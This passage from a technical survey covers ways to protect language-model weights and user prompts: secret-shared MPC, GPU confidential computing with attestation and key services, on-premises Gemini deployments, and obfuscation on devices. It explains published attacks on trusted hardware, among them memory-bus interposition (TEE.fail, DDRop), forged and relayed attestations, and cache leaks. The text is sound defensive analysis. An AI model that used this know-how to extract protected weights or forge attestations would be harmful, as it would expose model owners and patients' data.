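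Such checks do not stop two of three servers from pooling their shares. They also do not stop an owner from supplying a cheaper model than it promised, because the protocol guarantees a correct computation only on the inputs the parties provide.

### Two companies or one chip maker

Outsiders cannot test whether two companies are pooling their shares, because doing so leaves no trace in the protocol, whereas a researcher can buy a chip and attack it. The shares can also be combined years later if both companies kept them, for example after one company buys the other or a court orders both to hand over their records. But a dishonest employee or a break-in at one company exposes nothing by itself, while one flaw in a chip can expose every customer who relies on it.

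This advantage depends on the servers failing independently. Suppose each of three servers has a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking its shares (an invented figure). The chance that at least two leak is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012,

or 0.12 per cent. If a flaw in software that all three use adds a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing them together, the total rises to about 0.6 per cent, most of it from the shared flaw. A shared landlord has the same effect. Dong and colleagues rented all three of PUMA's servers from Alibaba Cloud, which is fine for a speed test, but in a real service it would put every share within reach of one company.

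Some organisations have accepted the non-collusion assumption. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish sugar-beet farmers traded production contracts in an auction run on secret shares. Their bids would have revealed their farms' finances to Danisco, the only company in Denmark that bought their beets, so Danisco, the farmers' association and the researchers who built the system each ran one of the three servers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google's exposure-notification system split phones' statistics between servers run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group and the US National Cancer Institute.

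No collusion is known in either case, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred, because it would probably have gone undetected. The Danish auction is better evidence that parties with opposed interests can agree on who should hold the shares. Both computations were also tiny compared with a language model's, so the servers were cheap to run.

For language models, suitable third parties are harder to find, because they need GPUs and fast connections as well as independence. *SharedRequest* (2026), which proposes a related way to hide prompts, suggests a company that sells privacy services or an organisation that already protects its employees' or clients' prompts. Its protocol can also require more parties to collude before privacy fails. Adding parties slows MPC, however. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two to five parties increased the running time of small neural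 networks from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a protocol whose traffic grows in proportion to the number of parties instead of its square.

A hospital and a model owner could copy the Danish arrangement by running one server each and asking a public body or an auditor to run the third. Neither would then have to trust the other, but both would rely on the third operator not to collude with either of them. A hospital could reasonably trust that operator more than a chip whose design it cannot inspect. If the model owner chooses and pays for all the servers, the chip maker is probably safer to trust, because it has less to gain from the hospital's records.

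## Closed weights in a customer's data centre: confidential computing on GPUs

If a hospital and a model owner cannot agree on a third company to hold shares, they can rely on chip makers instead. The owner's closed model then runs on a server in the hospital's building, inside a TEE that should hide the weights from the hospital's administrators. Google already offers some Gemini models this way.

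### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe each step of such a deployment in their design guide. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* (2026) describes a similar design for NVIDIA chips.

The owner first encrypts the weights with a random key, the data key. A key service, ideally on a machine the owner controls, encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. The owner can then send the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key over an ordinary network. AES-GCM, a standard cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as one message, so an owner would have to split a 180 GB model into at least three parts.

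The hospital also receives a loader, the program that will decrypt the weights and run the model. The loader is not secret, and anyone at the hospital could take it apart and find a data key stored inside it. It therefore requests the key from the key service after it starts. The key service must check that the request comes from the real loader in a real TEE, not from an altered copy on an ordinary machine.

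Attestation supplies the evidence. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. The machine combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement, by repeating the step

new value = H(old value, hash of the next program),

where H is a hash function. For a toy example, let H multiply the old value by 7, add the next program's hash and keep the last two digits. If the firmware, operating system and loader have the hashes 17, 42 and 58, the value goes from 0 to 17, then to 61 and finally to 85. If an administrator installs a different operating system with the hash 43, the final value is 92. An attacker could easily find another change that brings this toy value back to 85. With a real hash function such as SHA-384, nobody knows a feasible way to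 do so.

The processor signs the measurement with a private key that stays inside the chip, and the GPU signs a separate report. According to NVIDIA, the factory fuses the GPU's signing key into the silicon, where no software can read it, and NVIDIA's attestation service compares the evidence from both chips with known good values.

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the loader then obtains the data key in four steps.

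1. Inside the TEE, the loader generates a fresh public key and a matching private key.
2. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key. The loader sends this statement to the key service, together with the encrypted data key.
3. The key service checks the signature and the measurement. It should also refuse a TEE in debug mode, in which an administrator could watch the program run.
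4. If everything is in order, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back.

These messages cross the hospital's network, so an administrator can record them, but cannot decrypt the reply without the private key inside the TEE. The administrator also cannot substitute another public key, because the chip's signature would no longer match the statement.

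The loader now decrypts the weights inside the processor's TEE and encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own memory. How well they are protected there depends on the chip's generation. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. It also cannot encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so secure traffic between H100s must take a slower route through the processor. They say the next generation, Blackwell, has both kinds of encryption. NVIDIA's Blackwell-based B200 and B300 servers can protect a model spread over up to eight GPUs. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* reported in October 2026 that Google Cloud would be among the first to offer this protection for a whole rack, which can hold 72 GPUs.

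Users can check the same signed statement before they send a prompt, and can encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes open-source software that does this in Google's public cloud. The extra step matters less inside a hospital, because the hospital already has the records.

The signed statement identifies the loader, but not necessarily the model, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that can run many models. A user who wants proof of which model is running therefore needs a loader that also hashes the weights and includes the hash in the statement.

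### Who controls the key

Anyone who controls the key service can get the weights without attacking a chip. The most convenient choice is a cloud company's key service, since it may already support attestation. But a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account there can edit the rules to give themselves permission to decrypt, then download the model. A key service on the owner's machine avoids this, provided the owner's engineers write the attestation checks correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it, but this is difficult with some current TEEs because they have no permanent protected storage.

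A key service run by the hospital would not protect the weights from the hospital if only software rules guarded it, because the hospital's administrators could change the rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that owners of especially risky models keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the model.

The owner has to keep the list of acceptable measurements up to date. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in version 1 of the loader and the owner releases version 2. If the key service still accepts version 1, an attacker can start the old loader, pass attestation, receive the key and then use the flaw to take the weights.

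### Gemini in the customer's server room

*Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own buildings on Google Distributed Cloud, either in a version that stays connected to Google or in an air-gapped one with no connection to outside networks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by August the platform supported confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs.

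Google Cloud's *how it works* specifies a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs for the connected version. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of one H100, a slightly older GPU, at about $30,000. At that price, eight GPUs would cost about $240,000, excluding the rest of the server. The Magdeburg hospital runs its open model on a single H100. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, while Google supplies, installs and manages the software.

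The connected server has to keep proving its state to Google over the internet. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the protected virtual machines (simulated computers inside the server) shut down until it returns. Google could presumably use this to withdraw access, by no longer accepting attestations from a customer whose contract had ended. But a hospital would also lose access to a model running on its own premises if its internet connection failed for more than half an hour.

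Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that the system protects both Google's weights and the customer's prompts while they are in use. IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that when Google and NVIDIA announced Gemini on Blackwell chips in April 2026, they promised that even the operators of the infrastructure could not see or alter prompts and fine-tuning data.

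A hospital that owns the server probably cares more about another of Google's promises, that all its data will stay on its premises. The TEE does little to guarantee this. It prevents the hospital's administrators from looking inside Google's program, which makes it harder for them to find out what the program does with patient records. They can still control the network, but according to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, they must open their firewall to Google for management, attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check service". That service presumably looks for answers that repeat existing texts. Because a firewall cannot read encrypted traffic, a hospital should find out what the service sends before relying on the promise.

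The air-gapped version removes this problem. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, began offering it in April 2026, in its own data centres or in the customer's. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the protections in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and stores a marker. The customer then has to return the machine to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. New versions of the model arrive over a brief private connection, or Cirrascale replaces the whole server.

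Servers are shipped with the power off, so a replacement must either carry an encrypted copy of the model on its disks or load one after it arrives. The copy that disappears when a server loses power is therefore the decrypted one. It is also harder for Google to withdraw access without a connection, because it cannot reach the machine to stop it.

VentureBeat concludes that even someone who has the machine cannot get at the weights, which is a stronger claim than the chip vendors make. ANSSI found that the vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and attacks such as TEE.fail rely on physical access. Erasing memory at shutdown does not stop an attacker who taps the wires while the machine is running. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100. If it has the same gaps, the eight GPUs in the connected version either exchange data over unencrypted links inside a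 server that the customer owns, or lose speed by sending it through the CPU. The B300 servers in the air-gapped version should be better protected.

According to Shirodkar, the US government has authorised the air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret work. This is good evidence that the product protects a customer's data from outsiders, but weaker evidence that it protects Google's weights from the customer, since an intelligence agency has little reason to care about protecting the weights.

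The models on offer are more limited than Driggers's description of the product as "full blown Gemini" suggests. For the connected version, Google's documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a limit of 128,000 tokens, although Shirodkar had advertised Gemini's ability to analyse a million. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reports that the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on the air-gapped version in October. Both are Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line. A hospital should test the exact model it would get against open models before accepting this arrangement.

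### Everyone who has to be trusted

The phrase "trust the chip maker" leaves out most of the parties on whom the protection depends.

| Party | Examples | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU | A design flaw lets the host read protected memory or forge an attestation |
| Manufacturers and suppliers | Chip factories, Dell, shipping companies | Someone copies a signing key or tampers with a part before delivery |
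| Authors of firmware and drivers | Intel, NVIDIA, Dell | A flaw switches off protection while the chip still reports that all is well |
| Attestation services | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | The service approves a machine that it should reject |
| Operator of the key service | The model owner or a cloud company | The service releases the key to the wrong program |
| Authors and reviewers of the loaded code | The model owner, authors of Linux and PyTorch, outside auditors | The genuine program leaks weights or prompts |
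| Operator of the site | The hospital | Someone attacks the hardware physically |

The model owner and the hospital depend on this list to protect different secrets. The owner can trust its own code and key service, while the hospital has to trust the owner for both.

Attestation proves that a particular program is running, but not that the program is safe. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it does nothing with the weights and prompts except run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the owner and the operator of the machine share the code, or publish it so that users can check it too.

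The hospital also needs to check that the finished program matches the code it has read, because a model owner that builds the program alone could add a few lines that copy the prompts. One way to check is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. The hospital can then build its own copy, compute the measurement and compare it with the one the chip signed. Google supplies the Gemini software, so a customer has to rely on Google's own review unless Google lets it inspect and rebuild the code.

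The amount of code inside the TEE also affects the risk to the weights. Chrapek and colleagues compare Intel's two kinds of TEE: SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. TDX is much easier to use with complex AI software, but a flaw anywhere in that operating system can expose the weights. Gemini runs in protected virtual machines. NVIDIA's design also uses virtual machines, but reduces the risk by including only a minimal operating system.

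Separating some of these roles can help. Google's customers can now have Intel check the attestations for Confidential Space, a service in Google's public cloud, so they no longer have to rely on Google to verify the state of its own machines. Lugani and Narjala call this independent verification. The check is independent of Google, but Intel also designs some of the processors it covers, so it doesn't help a customer who distrusts Intel.

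This kind of trust adds up differently from trust in companies that hold secret shares. PUMA's protection fails only if two of its three servers do, but with a TEE a serious failure by any one party on the list may be enough. If six parties each had a 0.5 per cent chance of such a failure in a given year (an invented figure), and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be

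1 − 0.995⁶ = 0.030,

or 3 per cent. An outside review reduces the risk from one party but leaves the others unchanged.

NVIDIA also says that its design does not protect against flaws in the AI application itself, secure connections between applications, or stop the host from switching the machine off.

### How much speed the protection takes

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran Llama2 7B on one H100 with and without confidential computing. The protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 4.4 to 7.5 per cent, and the loss shrank with longer prompts and larger batches. Intel supported the work and provided hardware, so the study is more independent of NVIDIA than of Intel.

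On a single Intel processor without a GPU, with 1,024-token prompts in batches of six, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2 per cent and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7 per cent. Larger models had higher overheads because they needed two processors. TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, partly because the processors encrypt all traffic between them, and SGX's reached 230 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter Llama2 also took longer than 200 milliseconds per token, the limit that Chrapek and colleagues set to match human reading speed.

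NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal speed. Its test used Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, on a B300 server, with 1,024-token answers. The table shows the throughput loss.

| Requests at once | 1,024-token prompts | 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

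Twelve of the fourteen results are below 98 per cent of normal speed, and the average loss is 3.9 per cent, so "about 96 per cent" would be a fairer summary. But the largest loss only matches the largest that Chrapek and colleagues measured on the H100. They had expected Blackwell chips to lose more speed because of the additional encryption, and NVIDIA's results suggest that the extra loss is small.

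Both GPU tests compared a protected virtual machine with an unprotected one, so their figures leave out the slowdown from using a virtual machine at all, which Chrapek and colleagues measured at 1.8 to 5.4 per cent on Intel processors. NVIDIA also used recent software improvements that reduce the overhead, so a hospital with older software might lose more performance.

Small jobs generally suffer more because part of the overhead is fixed. A GPU does not run a model as one long program. The processor sends it many short tasks, and in protected mode each submission takes a little longer because of the encryption. If a task takes time w and the protection adds a delay f, the share of throughput lost is

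f / (w + f).

If each task were delayed by 0.01 milliseconds, for example, the delay would take up about 9 per cent of the total time for a 0.1-millisecond task and about 1 per cent for a 1-millisecond task. Long prompts and large batches give the GPU more arithmetic to do in each task, so the same delay matters less. Engineers can also bundle many tasks into one submission, which is one of the improvements NVIDIA used.

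This does not explain why, with short prompts, the loss rises from 2.0 per cent at 4 requests to 7.5 per cent at 128 before it falls again. NVIDIA names slower transfers between the processor and the GPU as the other main source of overhead. More requests mean more tokens to transfer, which may account for the rise.

Transfers have little effect on most inference because the weights stay on the GPU and a prompt is tiny by comparison. They matter much more when a model needs several machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB a second between protected virtual machines with one H100 each, compared with 40 GB a second without protection. A frontier model spread over such machines would slow down by far more than 8 per cent, so its owner would probably benefit more from Blackwell's encrypted links than from a slightly lower overhead on each chip.

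A hospital with a small model and few requests might not need a protected GPU. In the ETH tests, generating the same text cost up to twice as much on a protected GPU as on a protected Intel processor, because the GPU was expensive to rent and mostly idle. The processor's price advantage disappeared once 128 requests ran together. The processor also encrypts its memory, which the H100 does not.

All these overheads are very small compared with those of cryptography. By NVIDIA's worst figure, a protected GPU takes about 8 per cent longer to do the same work, whereas the fastest system for encrypted prompts takes about 3,000 times as long.

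### RAND's conditions for the most dangerous models

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels. The two highest, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous, and should withstand thieves ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the report strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, but only if the TEE includes protection against physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and stays there, and the code is fixed in advance, audited and signed. At SL5, RAND also recommends that the owner employ experts to search for unknown flaws in the system, including the TEE.

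A typical deployment on a customer's premises would not meet these conditions. An outside key service breaks the second, since the key exists outside the TEE. The model's owner can fix that by moving the service into the TEE, and can meet the third condition with audits and reproducible builds. But the owner cannot meet the first condition as long as chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and that condition matters most when the customer has the server.

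A separate RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is less careful on this point. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset storage company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". A model owner that took this literally could put a dangerous model in a customer's building, believing it had met RAND's first condition.

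## TEE.fail and other failures of trusted hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from current Intel and AMD TEEs. The attacker watches the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) put the equipment's cost at less than $1,000, while an earlier estimate for similar equipment was about $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that only a specialised laboratory could mount such an attack. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a host normally has both.

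### Encryption that repeats itself

A server processor encrypts data before writing it to memory. On current Intel and AMD servers this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext as long as the key doesn't change.

Suppose a program stores one patient's test result after another at the same address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts 58, 58, 13 and 58. The observer can't decrypt them, but can tell that the third patient's result differs from the others. An observer who also knows that the first patient tested negative can work out the other three results. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) used the same principle to recover a secret key from repeated ciphertexts of the numbers that a processor handles while signing with that key.

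Intel's older TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness, because its encryption also depended on a value that changed with every write. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory, far too little for a large language model. The server version protects up to 1 TB, and Intel dropped the changing value to reach that size.

WireTap and Battering RAM, published a month earlier, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes WireTap as earlier work by the same team that also matched repeating ciphertexts, whereas Battering RAM made several memory addresses lead to the same physical location.

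### Why one leaked key harms more than one machine

A remote party trusts an attestation because the chip maker has certified the key that signed it. Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from an Intel machine that had every security update and full trusted status. They could then attest that any program they chose was running in an Intel TEE when it was running with no protection.

The theft therefore affects people who never use the attacked machine. If a user accepts an attestation from any genuine Intel chip, a single leaked key can deceive that user. If each of 10,000 servers had a 0.01 per cent chance a year of having its key stolen (an invented figure), and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 63 per cent. A cloud company can also target a chosen customer without forging anything. The blogger deeglaze points out in *Move fast, make shit*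 that the company decides which machine runs each job, so it can send that customer's work to the one machine it has broken into.

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the software behind a chatbot's web page outside any TEE. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They could do this without stealing the GPU's signing key because they could forge the Intel evidence that should have tied the GPU to the right machine.

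For a model owner, forged attestations are a greater danger than someone reading the weights from memory. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 128 bits, which hold eight two-byte weights. Such blocks rarely repeat, so an observer would find few matches. But an attacker with a stolen attestation key could make an ordinary computer pass for a TEE running the owner's loader. The key service would then send it the data key, which decrypts the whole model. Giving each customer a different data key would not help much, because every copy contains the same weights.

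### When "out of scope" is a fair answer

Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address.

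Whether the vendors' answer is reasonable depends on who guards the server. Suppose a hospital rents a protected server from a cloud company whose buildings and staff it trusts, and worries only about remote attackers. The TEE deals with software attacks, and the chip maker can fairly leave physical attacks to the cloud company's guards.

The guards are less reassuring if the hospital distrusts the cloud company, since they work for that company. Even an honest company can employ a dishonest technician, receive a server tampered with in transit, or get a government order to open its racks.

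Trusted hardware is weakest when the model runs in the hospital's own server room and the model's owner suspects the hospital, whose staff can work on the server for as long as they like. With the connected version of Gemini, which runs on Intel processors, Google can rely on its contract and the customer's fear of being caught, which is probably enough for most hospitals. It would not be enough against a customer that secretly wanted the weights and expected to gain millions from them, because such a customer could easily afford the $1,000 of equipment. The skill needed for the attack costs more than the equipment, but each published attack makes that skill easier to acquire.

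Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, although TEE vendors assume the operator is trustworthy. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine located anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation. One of them, Secret, gave every participating machine the same master key, so extracting a key from one machine exposed the whole network's private data.

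### Attacks since TEE.fail

Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed a different weakness in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the fact that the processor cannot tell whether encrypted data from memory is current. Cryptographers call the missing property freshness. Suppose a program replaces "access allowed" with "access denied" in memory. If an attacker discards that write, the old ciphertext remains and still decrypts correctly to "access allowed" the next time the program checks.

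On Intel's TDX, the researchers used discarded writes to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation looked normal and a key service that refuses machines in debug mode would not have detected the change. They also got an altered virtual machine of their own to attest as a legitimate one, without stealing a signing key. Intel has a mode with extra integrity checks, but it prevents only the first attack.

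SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's TEE is more limited, and that both companies again said the attack falls outside their threat models. The device costs less than $200, and the attacker needs to visit the server only once, for a few minutes, before carrying out the rest of the attack in software.

Two attacks on AMD processors that became public in November 2026 need no physical access, so the vendors cannot give the same answer. Both require control of the hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, which a cloud company's administrators have. *SKYFALL* describes how an attacker with this control can recover a protected machine's data from traces the machine leaves in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. The other attack, Mior, also requires control of the server's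 startup firmware. According to Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, Mior can change a protected machine's memory and fake the signed report about the machine's software.

Locking the building does not stop either attack. Researchers have demonstrated both only in the laboratory, but a hospital that chose AMD's TEE to keep out remote administrators now has to ask whether its provider has addressed them.

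### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

An attacker can also deceive a user with a genuine attestation. When a user connects to a TEE over the internet, the TLS protocol encrypts the connection. TLS begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on fresh keys, and many services send the attestation during the handshake. The user then needs to know that the attestation comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

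Users often send a random number, which the chip includes in its signed statement. This prevents an attacker from replaying an old attestation, which would contain a different number. But an attacker who sits between the user and a genuine TEE can still relay the number to the TEE and return the fresh attestation to the user. Some services add the TEE's public key to the statement, which stops the relay unless the attacker has the matching private key.

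*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven ways of tying an attestation to the handshake, using ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. All seven allowed relaying. The resulting entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and describes an attack that uses a stolen temporary TLS key. The earlier *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found a related problem, in which an attacker diverts the user's connection to a different server.

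Researchers disagree about how much the need for a stolen key limits the danger. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that getting the key out of a TEE takes a physical attack, so a well-guarded building also protects against relays. Sakurai sets aside bugs in the program that uses the key and unknown flaws in the TEE. Sardar and colleagues say that relaying works without physical access, and that an attacker might predict a key instead of stealing it. For example, some AMD processors produced numbers that were not random enough while reporting no error. Skyfall, which became public after both papers, is another reason to doubt that extracting secrets from a TEE always takes a physical attack.

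The remedy is for the TEE to attest after the handshake and include in the attestation a value that both sides calculate from the connection's shared secret. In a relay, there are two connections with different secrets. If the secret is 31 on the user's connection to the attacker and 74 on the attacker's connection to the TEE, the chip signs a value calculated from 74. The user expects one calculated from 31 and rejects the attestation.

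Privasys, one of the affected companies, switched to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium had archived its own vulnerable version in July, and a proposed internet standard was withdrawn the next day. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix called TLSLatch that works with existing applications. TLSLatch attests the TEE's contribution to the shared secret and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

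### WhatsApp and the limits of an audit

WhatsApp encrypts messages between users so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. To summarise messages with AI, Meta sends them to a system called Private Processing, which runs on AMD and NVIDIA TEEs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm's security audit before launch found 28 problems, eight of them serious.

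Several of these problems were in how the system used the chips, not in the chips themselves. The system loaded some configuration files after taking the measurement, so a malicious employee could have added code that recorded every message without changing the attestation. The app also relied on the firmware to report which security updates it had, and compromised firmware could fake that report. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

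The audit also found that attestations contained no random number from the user. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta added the random number, which stops replay but, according to Sardar and colleagues, still allows relaying. Meta's updated specification combines a random number with the server's public key, but in September 2026 the same researchers judged this version vulnerable too. Trail of Bits recommends a stronger link based on a value from the handshake.

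Sardar and colleagues took no data from real systems and published no working attack, so they showed a flaw in the protocol, not that anyone has read WhatsApp messages. But more now depends on the system. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* describes Incognito Chat, a feature Meta announced in May 2026 that lets WhatsApp users hold whole conversations with Meta's AI inside a TEE.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, doubts that TEEs belong in encrypted messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, start from end-to-end encryption's mathematical guarantee that the company running the service cannot read the messages. They are more concerned about AI features that need a company's server than about those that run entirely on the user's phone. Trail of Bits is more optimistic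 and thinks TEEs can make server-based features private if developers get hundreds of details right.

The foundation has the better argument about what the user gives up. WhatsApp users don't have to trust Meta's servers with the content of their messages unless they use the AI features, which make them rely on AMD, NVIDIA and Meta's own code. Meta also runs the servers, so the company that the TEE should keep out is also responsible for preventing physical attacks. Meta has restricted which processors the system accepts and published the identities of approved machines in outside logs. These measures make it harder for a stranger to add a compromised machine, but Meta still controls the approved ones.

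### What an update can fix and what needs a new chip

Software updates can fix mistakes like those in WhatsApp's configuration files, and protocol changes can stop relay attacks. Some processor flaws can also be patched, though not always at the first attempt. Skyfall, for example, partly exploited gaps in AMD's protection against an earlier attack.

A chip maker can revoke a stolen attestation key, but only after someone discovers the theft. Updates to the trusted firmware also replace attestation keys. Neither measure stops a host that still has the machine from repeating the attack and extracting the new key.

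Deterministic encryption and the lack of freshness checks are part of the processor's design. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale. Software can make TEE.fail harder to carry out by adding a changing counter to sensitive data before the processor encrypts it, so the ciphertexts stop repeating. A reader's comment under Schneier's article quotes a version that adds 64 bits to every 64 bits of data, which would double the memory needed. That is acceptable for a few keys but expensive for a large model.

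Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would end SGX, its older server TEE, after the coming generation of processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists the planned additions to TDX, without dates, as protected connections to other devices, post-quantum cryptography and better attestation. None of these would protect encrypted memory against replay or stop the same data at the same address from producing the same ciphertext. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, so vulnerable processors will probably remain in use for years.

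A hospital also can't rely on the CVE catalogue to learn about these weaknesses. Sardar and colleagues note that neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has an entry.

For now, the main defence is to check who has the machine. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for the processor's unique identification number. The user compares this number with the one in the chip's attestation. A key stolen from another machine fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different number. The check adds about five milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm TEEs, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only on simulated hardware. Intel and AMD have similar methods for their own chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register of where machines are, and its members may have to visit a machine before adding it.

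All these methods assume that the organisation protects its servers properly. They work for a hospital that trusts a cloud company's buildings, but not for a model owner that suspects the hospital, because the certificate would only confirm that the hospital has the machine. The hospital and the owner could put the server in a guarded building run by a third company that both trust. The owner would then be safer from the hospital, but the patient records would have to leave the premises, which the hospital wanted to avoid.

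## Scrambled weights on users' devices, and what provable obfuscation would add

Phones and laptops have small TEEs and usually lack protected GPUs like those that run Gemini in a customer's data centre. A company that wants to put its own model on a hospital's laptops could run the whole model slowly inside the TEE, or run it fast on the GPU and leave the weights exposed. Researchers have proposed a compromise called TEE-shielded partition. The TEE does the light steps, such as softmax and normalisation, and the unprotected GPU does the heavy matrix multiplications with disguised weights.

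### Why the disguise has to be cheap

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, tested their method on a laptop with an Intel TEE and an NVIDIA gaming GPU. BERT and GPT-2 were too large for the TEE. With image models that did fit, their method took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected GPU, and running everything inside the TEE took 8 to 9 times as long as their method. Using the TEE alone therefore took somewhere between 22 and 43 times as long as using the unprotected GPU.

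Adding a random number to every weight would be a very safe disguise. If X is the input, W the weights and R the random numbers, the GPU computes X(W + R), and the TEE subtracts XR to get XW. But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so using the GPU saves the TEE no computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, use this example to explain why practical schemes need a disguise with more structure.

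In BERT-base, many weight matrices have 768 rows and 768 columns. Removing a fully random R of that size takes about 590,000 multiplications per token. If every column of R is a multiple of one secret column, removing it takes only about 1,500. The saving comes entirely from this pattern in R, which an attacker can look for.

### A two-by-two example

Another kind of disguise multiplies the weights by a secret matrix Q, which only the TEE knows.

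| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Weights W | 1, 4 | 2, 5 |
| Secret matrix Q | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Disguised weights WQ | 5, 14 | 7, 19 |
| Inverse of Q | 3, −2 | −1, 1 |

Let the input be (3, 2). The GPU multiplies it by the disguised weights and gets

(3·5 + 2·7, 3·14 + 2·19) = (29, 80).

The TEE multiplies this by the inverse of Q:

(29·3 − 80·1, −29·2 + 80·1) = (7, 22).

This is the answer the original weights would give. Someone who sees only the disguised weights can't work out W, because many other pairs of W and Q produce the same four numbers. The TEE must also keep (7, 22) secret, because someone could normally calculate W from two such results for different inputs.

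For a large matrix, multiplying by the inverse of Q would take as much work as the original multiplication. Amulet avoids this by building the inverse into the next layer's disguised weights. The GPU passes (29, 80) directly to that layer, whose weights cancel the old disguise and apply a new one. The TEE only has to disguise the input and recover the final answer.

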